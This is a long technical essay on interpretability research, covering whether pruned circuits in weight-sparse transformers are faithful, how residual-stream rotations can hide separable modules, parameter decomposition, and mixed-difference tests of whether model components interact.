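*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication using two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the sparse ones, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights are non-zero. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

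Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. But earlier research found that a network with random weights can perform well on vision tasks once parts of it are masked, so Drori checked whether the circuits reflected what the full models do.

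One check used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted these words with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes. Still, the result shows that a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model performs the task.

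Some parts also behaved differently inside the circuit. In the original model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. The pruned version of this head attended equally to every word, because pruning had removed its queries and keys. It still worked because its values were large only on names. An explanation based on the pruned circuit would therefore leave out how the original model finds the name.

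Individual nodes changed roles too. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another detected questions only after pruning. These changes are direct evidence that the nodes do not work in isolation, because removing the rest of the network altered their activity. They do not show how the rest of the network influenced the nodes, which may have lost ordinary weighted inputs as well as a shared scale or attention pattern.

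The most revealing check used new inputs in which both people had the same gender. In the prompts used for pruning the "him" or "her" circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works on same-gender pairs. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it cannot have relied on the second rule.

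Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs, so they had implemented the wrong rule. Others generalized well. Changing only the seed therefore produced explanations of the same model that made opposite predictions.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results are little evidence for or against sparse training itself. The results also do not refute every circuit found by Gao and colleagues. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, which is the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The two projects also ablated nodes differently. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than using averages, which would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun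 task. One commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful.

Choosing a better measure of faithfulness is difficult. Drori also ablated each of the model's nodes alone to find the 20 most important, then checked how many of them appeared in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and may only have kept other activations in their usual range, so leaving them out might not have made an explanation wrong.

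### How the final normalization shrinks circuits

Drori suspected that so few nodes were enough partly because pruning shrank the residual stream, so the final normalization amplified what remained, as in Zhang's circuits.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the correct answer and the normalization scale is 5. Their combined contribution to the logit is 10/5 = 2. If pruning keeps only four of these nodes and the scale falls to 1, their contribution is also 2/1 = 2. The four nodes therefore appear to account for the whole effect, although at the original scale they would contribute only 0.4.

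To test this, Drori froze all the pruned model's normalization scales at their values in the original model. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. The small circuits therefore depended on a change of scale that pruning caused.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. Circuits found with frozen scales generalized better to same-gender pairs for the model with 3,072 channels, but worse for the model with 1,024. Drori found the second result surprising and suggests that one model may have had unlucky pruning settings, since all 100 runs for each model used settings from a single search. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle, because otherwise a circuit can benefit from this amplification, but it does not solve the whole problem.

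A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, argued more generally that a search that can remove many nodes at once can choose a set whose effects cancel to give the right answer. Suppose the node a researcher keeps adds 1 to a logit, while two others add 4 and −4. Removing both leaves the total at 1, so the remaining node looks sufficient, but removing only the one that adds 4 changes the total to −3.

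The commenter proposed ablating random subsets of the unwanted nodes, or subsets chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. A good circuit should keep working whichever of these nodes are missing. This should also make freezing unnecessary, because some of these tests leave most of the residual stream in place and so give the circuit no extra amplification. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular inputs, so the commenter suggested making it choose one subset for a whole batch.

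Bushnaq and colleagues build such a test into their decomposition method. They train the parts so that removing any combination of the ones an input does not need, even a combination chosen adversarially, leaves the output intact. This is much closer to requiring isolation than a single ablation with everything outside the circuit fixed.

### More than one answer

Even a perfectly accurate search may have no single correct circuit to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with the same structure as Gong and colleagues' formula for backups, in which the output is 1 if either of two nodes, A and B, is 1. Both nodes copy the same input, so either one alone reproduces the output. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because the two single-node circuits are the same size. Intervening on individual nodes does identify the correct circuit, because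 only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts what happens when one of them changes.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the same problem for language models. A circuit is faithful if it loses no more than a set amount of accuracy, and a model has non-unique circuits if two different ones are faithful. The problem is worse when the two share few connections, because someone who has found one may know very little about the other.

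Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the way circuits are compared can make them appear to agree. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared circuits from a dense model with those from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each and measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either list. The overlap was 0.666, about what two lists with eight heads in common would give.

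Many heads had tied scores, however, and the software broke ties by head number, so the same heads tended to enter both lists. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. Another comparison, which grouped connections by layer and type, gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the random baseline of 0.155. These results remove the evidence that the models share a circuit, but they do not prove that the models use different algorithms, because separately trained networks can put the same operation in different heads.

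Circuit size was more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked models by the share of nodes in their circuits, using models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how they represented queries and keys. They point out that a reproducible ranking by size does not mean the search found the same components. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size that Gao and colleagues reported could likewise be reproducible even if repeated searches selected different nodes.

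Sheng and Fu also found some functional separation. They removed the nodes that were in a circuit for combining proof rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is half of a double dissociation, in one trained model, and the nodes mattered much more for some combinations than for others. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the loss threshold, how they handled ties, and a random baseline with any claim about circuits.

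### Interpreting one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a sparse model without extracting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

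To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied. A good description had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight only in the other places had to recover no more than 25%, and the function could apply to at most half of the text. The strictest measure required a description to pass reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
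|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only non-zero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strictest results. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but sparse models always had higher rates. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably.

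This method avoids some of the problems with pruned circuits. Removing one weight leaves almost all of the model in place, so the normalization scale should barely change and the other units can keep their usual roles. Describing individual weights can also show detail that is not visible in a neuron's overall activity. One neuron appeared to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights mattered for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits.

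But removing weights one at a time cannot reveal how they interact, and a weight with a backup will look unimportant. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also caution that a description covers when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most descriptions refer to a single token, and they rarely extend beyond two or three neighbouring ones. None refers to a condition that has to be tracked across a whole text, such as being inside an open string. The bracket-counting circuit depends on this kind of long-range information, so even accurate descriptions of its individual weights might not reveal that it would fail on a long context.

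## Can densely connected weights hide separable modules?

Missing weights do not guarantee separable modules, and separable modules do not need missing weights. Take a layer with two channels and the matrix

```
2 1
1 2
```

No entry is zero, so each output depends on both inputs. The layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). The sum of the two outputs is 3(x₁ + x₂), and their difference is x₁ − x₂. The layer therefore triples the sum and leaves the difference alone, and neither quantity affects the other. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that one measures the sum and the other the difference, the same layer has the matrix

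```
3 0
0 1
```

With one channel per block, clusterability rises from 0.8 to 1. The increase is larger for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It scores 0.2, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, but the same rotation makes it diagonal, with entries 3 and −1, and raises its score to 1.

This example shows that two parts can be completely separate even when the weights, as written, have no block structure. The parts are then directions in activation space rather than sets of channels.

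### Rotating a whole transformer

The same trick works on each section of a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating the stream together with the matrices attached to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress language models.

Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I, and replace the residual stream x by Qx. Each matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, has its output multiplied by Q, and each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ. The reading matrices then compute WQᵀQx = Wx, so every hidden unit, query, key, value and logit keeps its old value.

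Normalization sits between the writing and the reading, but it does not get in the way. RMSNorm without its per-channel gains divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Rotation preserves length, so

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q · RMSNorm(x).

The gains would break this by scaling individual channels, but we can fold them into the next matrix. LayerNorm needs one more step because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all channels are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves an RMSNorm.

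The four-channel network from the first section shows what this does to a clusterability score. Turn channels 1 and 3 by 45 degrees so that they hold (r₁ + r₃)/√2 and (r₁ − r₃)/√2, and treat channels 2 and 4 the same way. The weights into the two hidden units change as follows:

| Hidden unit | Weights before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|
| A's | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) |
| B's | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) |

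Each unit now reads all four channels with equal strength, and the clusterability of the matrix falls from 1 to 0.5, which is chance level. Yet h_A, h_B and F are unchanged for every input, and the mixed difference is still zero. Anyone can make a block-sparse transformer look dense in this way, but this changes only the individual matrices. Virtual weights between hidden units in different layers stay the same, so a researcher who scored those could still find the blocks.

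Ashkboos and colleagues' compression results show that the original axes can hide useful structure in real models. When they deleted the rows or columns with the smallest weights, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. After they rotated the residual stream towards the directions in which its activity varies most, deleting a quarter of the channels of Llama 2 70B raised its perplexity only from 3.32 to 4.60. The rotation exposed little-used directions rather than modules.

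### One basis for every matrix

The freedom to rotate does not extend to the MLP's hidden units. Suppose two hidden units receive the inputs (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees anticlockwise, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the hidden units would therefore change what the network computes. Reordering them would not, but any exact blocks among them have to be groups of whole units.

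The stream itself has only one rotation to spend. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that the embedding, all the layers and the output matrix must share it. Hidden blocks therefore require a single basis that suits every matrix at once, and such a basis may not exist. Suppose a second layer follows the one above and multiplies channel 1 by 2 and channel 2 by 1. In the original axes this layer is perfectly separated. In the turned axes, which separate the first layer, its matrix is

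```
1.5 0.5
0.5 1.5
```

Each layer consists of two independent parts, but the parts differ between the layers, and no single choice of axes separates both. This is the misaligned-block problem from the second section, in a form that reordering the channels cannot reveal.

Ashkboos and colleagues had a similar problem. They planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but the main directions of activity differed from layer to layer, so they gave each layer its own rotation and had to add a matrix to every residual connection to translate between the bases. Their result does not rule out a common basis for modules, because the directions with the most activity need not be the ones that separate functions. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) is closer to a search for hidden structure in the weights, since it looks for rotations that make the weight matrices easy to approximate with structured ones.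 But its aim is also compression, and a matrix that compresses well need not split into independent blocks.

### Silent and cancelling connections

Weights can also join two parts without coupling them on the inputs that the network actually receives.

One reason is that a connection may carry no signal. In the second section's example, the unit h_C = ReLU(r₁ + r₃ − 12) joined the two blocks, and the mixed difference was 2 when B's channels rose from (1, 1) to (5, 3). If they rise only to (2, 1), r₁ + r₃ is at most 10 in all four cases, so the unit stays at zero. F is then 6, 8, 8 and 10, and the mixed difference is zero. On a dataset where the sum stays below 12, the blocks contribute additively even though weights connect them.

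Connections can also cancel each other. Suppose A's unit reads B's two channels with opposite signs, so that h_A = ReLU(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − r₄). If B's channels always hold the same value, they add nothing to the unit's input. With A at (1, 1), the unit outputs 2 whether B is at (1, 1) or (3, 3). If B is at (5, 3), its channels no longer cancel and the unit outputs 4.

In both cases the separation depends on the inputs as much as on the weights. Exact zeros, under the conditions in the second section, separate two blocks on every possible input, whereas blocks joined by a silent connection are separate only on inputs that don't activate it. A model that looks modular on news articles could therefore stop being modular on computer code, without any change to its weights.

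Interventions can also break the separation, because they put the network into states that its inputs never produce. In the cancelling example, suppose B is at (3, 3) and a researcher sets channel 4 to zero. A's unit rises from 2 to 5, although B has no influence on it in normal operation. Whether the blocks count as separable therefore depends on which inputs and interventions the claim covers.

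### Looking for modules by function

If the weights alone cannot reveal such modules, researchers have to look at what each part of the network does. In an early attempt, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and learned a binary mask over its weights, keeping enough of them to perform one subtask. A penalty removed weights that the subtask did not need. They masked weights instead of clustering units because two functions can share a unit while using different weights.

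In one experiment, networks learned to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The researchers then removed all the weights that the mask had kept for one pair:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1's | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Pair 2's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Pair 1's | 2% | 100% |
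| LSTM (recurrent) | Pair 2's | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation in networks not trained for modularity, and it is almost perfect in the LSTM. The LSTM received both pairs together, while the feedforward network received one pair at a time with the other set to zero, so the feedforward result provides little evidence about whether the two sums would interfere with each other.

The networks had learned the same operation twice. When they instead had to add or multiply using shared inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They also found specialized weights in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When they removed the weights needed only for one class, accuracy on that class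 fell sharply and accuracy on the others hardly changed. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often share a blue background.

The weakness of this method is that a mask can create a function as well as find one, as Drori's nonsense pronoun task showed. Deleting the weights the mask keeps from the full network partly guards against this, because it checks that the network depends on them. Bushnaq and colleagues also object that the mask is trained with all the unwanted weights removed at once, and would probably fail if only some of them were removed.

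Other researchers group units instead of weights. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) distinguishes between grouping by upstream and downstream information. Two units are similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, and similar downstream if they affect the same outputs. These groupings can differ. For example, two units that both detect the word "not" belong together upstream but apart downstream if one feeds a grammar prediction and the other a sentiment score. Neither grouping establishes separability, because units that respond to similar inputs may still depend on units in other groups, and units that affect the same output may or may not do so additively.

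### Singular directions

Transformers mix many functions within each attention head, so the useful parts may be directions inside a head. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) looks for these directions with the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads the input's component along one direction, scales it, and writes the result along an output direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

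They applied this to every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small and learned a mask over the pieces for each of three tasks. The penalty favoured small masks. Pieces that were switched off received activations from an altered prompt instead of zeros.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence from the full model | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% |
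| Give a number greater than an earlier one | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% |

A few directions are enough to stay fairly close to the model's output probabilities, but the answer can still differ most of the time, as in the number task, where only 33% of answers matched.

Head 9.6 is one of the name movers in the Mary and John task. One of its directions responds to the first token of any text. Another is positive on names (3.5 on average) and negative on action words such as "went" (−4.4). A third is strongest on names, often more so at their first mention. Ahmad and colleagues take this as evidence that a single head performs several independent computations.

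The evidence for several roles is stronger than the evidence that those roles are independent. Every matrix, even a random one, has orthogonal singular directions, so their orthogonality is not a finding about the network. Later computation can also mix these directions. All of a head's query-key directions contribute scores to one softmax, where their effects multiply, and each hidden unit in an MLP combines the directions that the MLP reads. Ahmad and colleagues had to treat the query-key matrices differently from the rest because a single softmax cannot keep two sets of scores separate. They also note that they decompose each matrix without regard to the others, that a singular direction is not guaranteed to match a real subroutine, and that they tested only one small model.

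### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition drops the requirement that the pieces be at right angles and chooses them by their effect on the model's output. Braun, Bushnaq and co-workers introduced it in 2025, then a version that needs less compute later that year, and tested both mainly on toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to a whole language model of 67 million parameters, using the method applied to attention scores in an earlier section.

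The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent features in superposition. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. Training favors decompositions in which few pieces are necessary for each token and each piece is necessary for few tokens. As the previous section described, it also favors an output that changes little when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed.

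About 10,000 pieces were in use across the model's 24 decomposed matrices, but on average only 205 of them, or 2.1%, were needed for a token. If that is right, most of a dense model's weights contribute almost nothing on any one token. But keeping only the pieces with some estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

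How separate are the pieces? Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary pieces, using the same removals for a whole batch of text. The longer the search ran, the worse the damage:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Certain combinations of the pieces that a token does not need can still change its output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable, since an unlimited search can exploit noise, but they expect that better methods could achieve much greater robustness.

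The researchers also roughly estimated how much the pieces interact at the MLPs' hidden units. In the first layer, most pairs of pieces interacted weakly. Many of the strong interactions were between pieces that are usually necessary together, which the researchers had grouped into larger components, or involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. Hidden blocks would look similar, with strong coupling inside each group and a small shared core. But the second layer had many more interactions. The researchers call the estimate very preliminary, and it does not measure whether any of the interactions affect the output.

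In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since applied parameter decomposition to Qwen3-8B, a model over 100 times larger. They also decompose the activations and tie each piece of a weight matrix to the features it reads or writes. They add this constraint partly because the same weights can otherwise be decomposed in many different ways.

### Can one find modules anywhere?

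A serious objection is that researchers who can choose any basis might find modules in every network, and those modules would reflect the search instead of the model.

The objection is correct for a single matrix. The singular value decomposition makes any square matrix diagonal by rotating its inputs and outputs separately. A matrix with d rows and columns has d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries, and the two rotations together have the same number of adjustable angles, enough to make all those entries zero.

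A single rotation shared by a whole transformer has far less freedom. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the residual stream has 768 channels, so a rotation has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable angles. The model has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, and splitting it into two equal blocks would require setting about 14 million of them to zero. The axes inside attention heads add some freedom, but not nearly enough to do this by chance. A rotation that came close would be strong evidence of real structure.

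Methods that pick different parts for different inputs have much more freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training input gets its own set of weights, which produces the right output on that input and is declared the only necessary part there. This "decomposition" matches the model perfectly and uses one part at a time, but it is a lookup table that could have been built without examining the model's internals. Their training rule excludes it, because switching on the parts meant for other inputs would ruin the output.

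Several kinds of evidence could answer the objection for a real decomposition. The decomposition should predict the effects, on new inputs, of interventions that the search did not use. The same search should fail on a network with no modules to find, such as one with shuffled weights. Widening the search should not keep producing more modules.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the last of these tests. They varied the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count uses a stricter definition of "in use" than the 10,000 above. When they ran the same comparison on transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP layers with features that are rarely active, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. In one pair of transcoders, 57% of the smaller one's features matched more than one feature in the larger one, which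 suggests that the extra features were fragments of the old ones. The comparable figure for parameter decomposition was 2.7%.

Repeating the search with different random seeds did not produce the same pieces, although the runs agreed far more than chance would predict. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with its most similar counterpart in another run, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. When both had to match, it was only 0.28. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a list of its modules would be one valid description among several.

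Agreement between runs would not be conclusive either. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81 on this kind of test, well above parameter decomposition, yet the number of features they produce grows whenever the search allows more.

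## How can one test whether two blocks are separable?

Candidate blocks can come from the raw weights, from a rotated basis or from a decomposition of the parameters. The same test works for all of them, because it depends only on how the network responds when the blocks change. A researcher first has to choose:

- an output F, usually the difference between two logits
- the set of inputs on which the blocks should be separable
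- a tolerance, such as 0.1 in the logit difference
- the layer at which to change the blocks, and the altered values to use, such as the values each block takes on another input from the set

The researcher then runs the network four times on each input (unchanged, with A changed, with B changed, and with both changed) and computes the mixed difference. Averaging its absolute size over the inputs keeps positive and negative interactions from cancelling. The largest values also matter, since a few inputs may account for most of the interaction.

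Isolation must be checked separately. The researcher changes B but not A, then compares A's activity in the later layers with its activity in the unchanged run.

### A worked example

In the four-channel network, let A's channels be (a, a) and B's be (b, b), and let F be the sum of the four channels after RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides each channel by √((a² + b²)/2), so F = (2a + 2b)/√((a² + b²)/2).

| a, b | Scale | Each of A's normalized channels | F | F with the scale frozen at 1 |
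|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1 | 2.236 | 1.342 | 3.578 | 8 |
| 1, 3 | 2.236 | 0.447 | 3.578 | 8 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

The mixed difference is 0.845. With the scale frozen at its original value of 1, the difference is 12 − 8 − 8 + 4 = 0, so normalization accounts for the whole interaction. Isolation also fails, as it did when the same network had an RMSNorm before its MLP. This failure is not visible in A's channels before the normalization, because they stay at 1 when only B changes.

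A mixed difference of zero for one pair of changes does not prove additivity. Suppose each block's channels change from 1 to −1 instead of from 1 to 3. Their squares stay the same, so the scale is 1 in all four runs. F is 4, 0, 0 and −4, so the mixed difference is zero, although the same network failed the test when the channels changed from 1 to 3. The altered values therefore have to cover the range of values that the blocks take on the chosen inputs.

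### Mixed differences from standard experiments

Many published activation-patching experiments already contain half of the test. A researcher can run the model on the original prompt and insert one component's value from an altered prompt, or run it on the altered prompt and insert the component's original value. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that these two estimates of the component's effect differ by exactly the mixed difference between the component and everything that bypasses it.

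The gap can be very large. For one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the first method gave an effect of 0.29 on the logit difference and the second gave 2.58. The mixed difference is therefore −2.28, nearly as large in magnitude as the second estimate.

To learn whether two particular blocks interact, one has to change those two blocks. A mixed difference between one head and the rest of the model does not identify which other parts the head interacts with. For example, four of GPT-2's backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four had negative interactions with the rest of the model. But for three of them, the interaction with the name movers as a group was at most 0.02 in size.

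The paper also bounds the mixed difference by the product of the size of the change in the component, the size of the change in what bypasses it, and the greatest curvature of the output between the four runs. Small changes therefore make almost any model look additive. When the altered prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two patching methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, where the altered prompts used different names and repeated none of them, the correlation was 0.15.

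A test like this should also give zero when the parts are separate. Transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr provide a control, because each program variable has its own directions in the residual stream. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, every mixed difference was below 0.00001. The other 30 had real interactions, for example where a later step compared two counts that both changed.

### Which route carries the interaction?

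If the mixed difference exceeds the tolerance, freezing intermediate values can show how the blocks affect each other. The researcher saves the normalization scales from the unchanged run, uses them in all four runs, and recomputes the mixed difference. The researcher then also freezes the attention patterns, and finally the gates, including the selected experts and their weights in a mixture-of-experts model. The change in the mixed difference at each step is the newly frozen route's contribution.

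*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, gives formulas for the first two steps. Each LayerNorm still subtracts the mean of its current input, which is a linear step, but multiplies by the saved scale factor instead of computing a new one. Attention recomputes its values and averages them using the saved attention weights.

In a model with gated MLPs, everything left after all three steps is linear, so a nonzero mixed difference means there is a bug in the code. In a model with ordinary MLPs, any remaining mixed difference comes from hidden units that combine inputs from both blocks. These units connect the blocks through the weights, so the researcher can look for them directly.

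The amount assigned to each route depends on the order in which the routes are frozen. Suppose A supplies a number a, and B controls a gate g that multiplies it and a scale s that divides it, so F = ag/s. Changing A raises a from 1 to 2. Changing B raises g from 1 to 3 and s from 1 to 2.

| Frozen | F with neither, A, B, both changed | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 1.5, 3 | 0.5 |
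| Scale | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 2 |
| Gate | 1, 2, 0.5, 1 | −0.5 |
| Scale and gate | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |

If the scale comes first, it carries −1.5 and the gate carries 2. If the gate comes first, it carries 1 and the scale carries −0.5. Both pairs add up to 0.5, and neither is more correct. Three routes have six possible orders, and computing all of them takes 32 runs per input (four runs for each of the eight combinations of frozen routes). Reporting the range over all orders is safer than reporting the result for a single order.

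The example also shows that two larger interactions with opposite signs can add up to a small one. Blocks that pass the test because of this cancellation may fail it on inputs where only one of the routes is active.

The same ambiguity appears in a trained model. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced the output of an early MLP layer with its output on another prompt, then held the late attention layers, the late MLPs or both at their original outputs. Holding both removed 82% of the squared change in the model's answer. Of those 82 percentage points, 17 were due only to attention and 57 only to the MLPs. The other 8 are credited to whichever group the researcher holds first, so late attention accounts for either 17% or 25% of the squared change.

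### What freezing answers

In the worked example, raising a from 1 to 3 lowered F from 4 to 3.578 under normal conditions but raised it to 8 with the scale frozen. The frozen result shows what A contributes at a given scale, while the normal result shows how the network changes when A does.

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the best-known use of freezing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with transcoder features, added correction terms so that the activity on one prompt matched the original exactly, and then froze the attention patterns and normalization denominators. This made each feature's input an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activity times a fixed weight. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had built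 a similar graph for GPT-2 Small and explained the attention scores in a separate step.

These sums are not evidence that a model's parts are additive, because freezing the attention patterns and scales made the parts additive. The sums describe the computation on one prompt given those frozen values, but do not show how the model set them. Ge and colleagues point out that their method ablates nothing, so backup components cannot distort the result. For the same reason, it cannot reveal a backup component that is inactive on the prompt.

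#### Checking the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. Some of these tests come close to checking isolation. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had one path from the words about sport and another from the name. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the answer "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group.

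Claude 3.5 Haiku used separate paths to compute the last digit and the approximate size of 36 + 59. When researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, but the path for size stayed mostly intact. They did not test whether the two paths contribute additively.

The researchers also ablated every feature in each graph, over 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is evidence that the graphs show which features affect which others, but two aspects of the experiments make it weaker than it looks.

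The researchers kept the attention patterns frozen during the interventions, so neither the prediction nor the test included any effect of a feature on where the model attends. A direct connection between two features is also, in their words, "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the intervention measures the same fixed weights that produced the graph. The informative cases are chains, where suppressing one feature should change a second, which should change a third.

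The interventions were also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values.

#### Limits of the graphs

The first limit that Ameisen and colleagues list is that their graphs do not explain attention, which was the problem in the "Aunt Sally" example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step worked by directing attention. The researchers report that in many cases this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless".

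They also list reconstruction errors. Without the correction terms, their largest set of transcoder features for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Even a perfect match would not guarantee that the features compute the result the same way the original MLPs do.

The graphs show only features that are active on the prompt. This omission matters most for separability because one part of a model can affect another by keeping it inactive. In Haiku, features for well-known names suppress features that lead the model to decline a question. On a prompt with a famous name, the graph omits both the suppressed features and their connection to the name features.

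### Interactions and gradients

Four runs per pair of blocks require a lot of compute when there are thousands of components. Gradients require much less, since one backward pass estimates the effect of every component, but a standard gradient only measures the effects of tiny changes made one at a time.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how gradients and single removals can miss interactions in attention. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first position's score moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens if only the second score is removed. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The mixed difference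 is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the two scores interact even though the gradient for each is zero.

They call this attention self-repair. Every input they tested in language models had some cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. More positions then enter the calculation, including some with different values, so the gradient no longer cancels.
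- It treats the normalization scale as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

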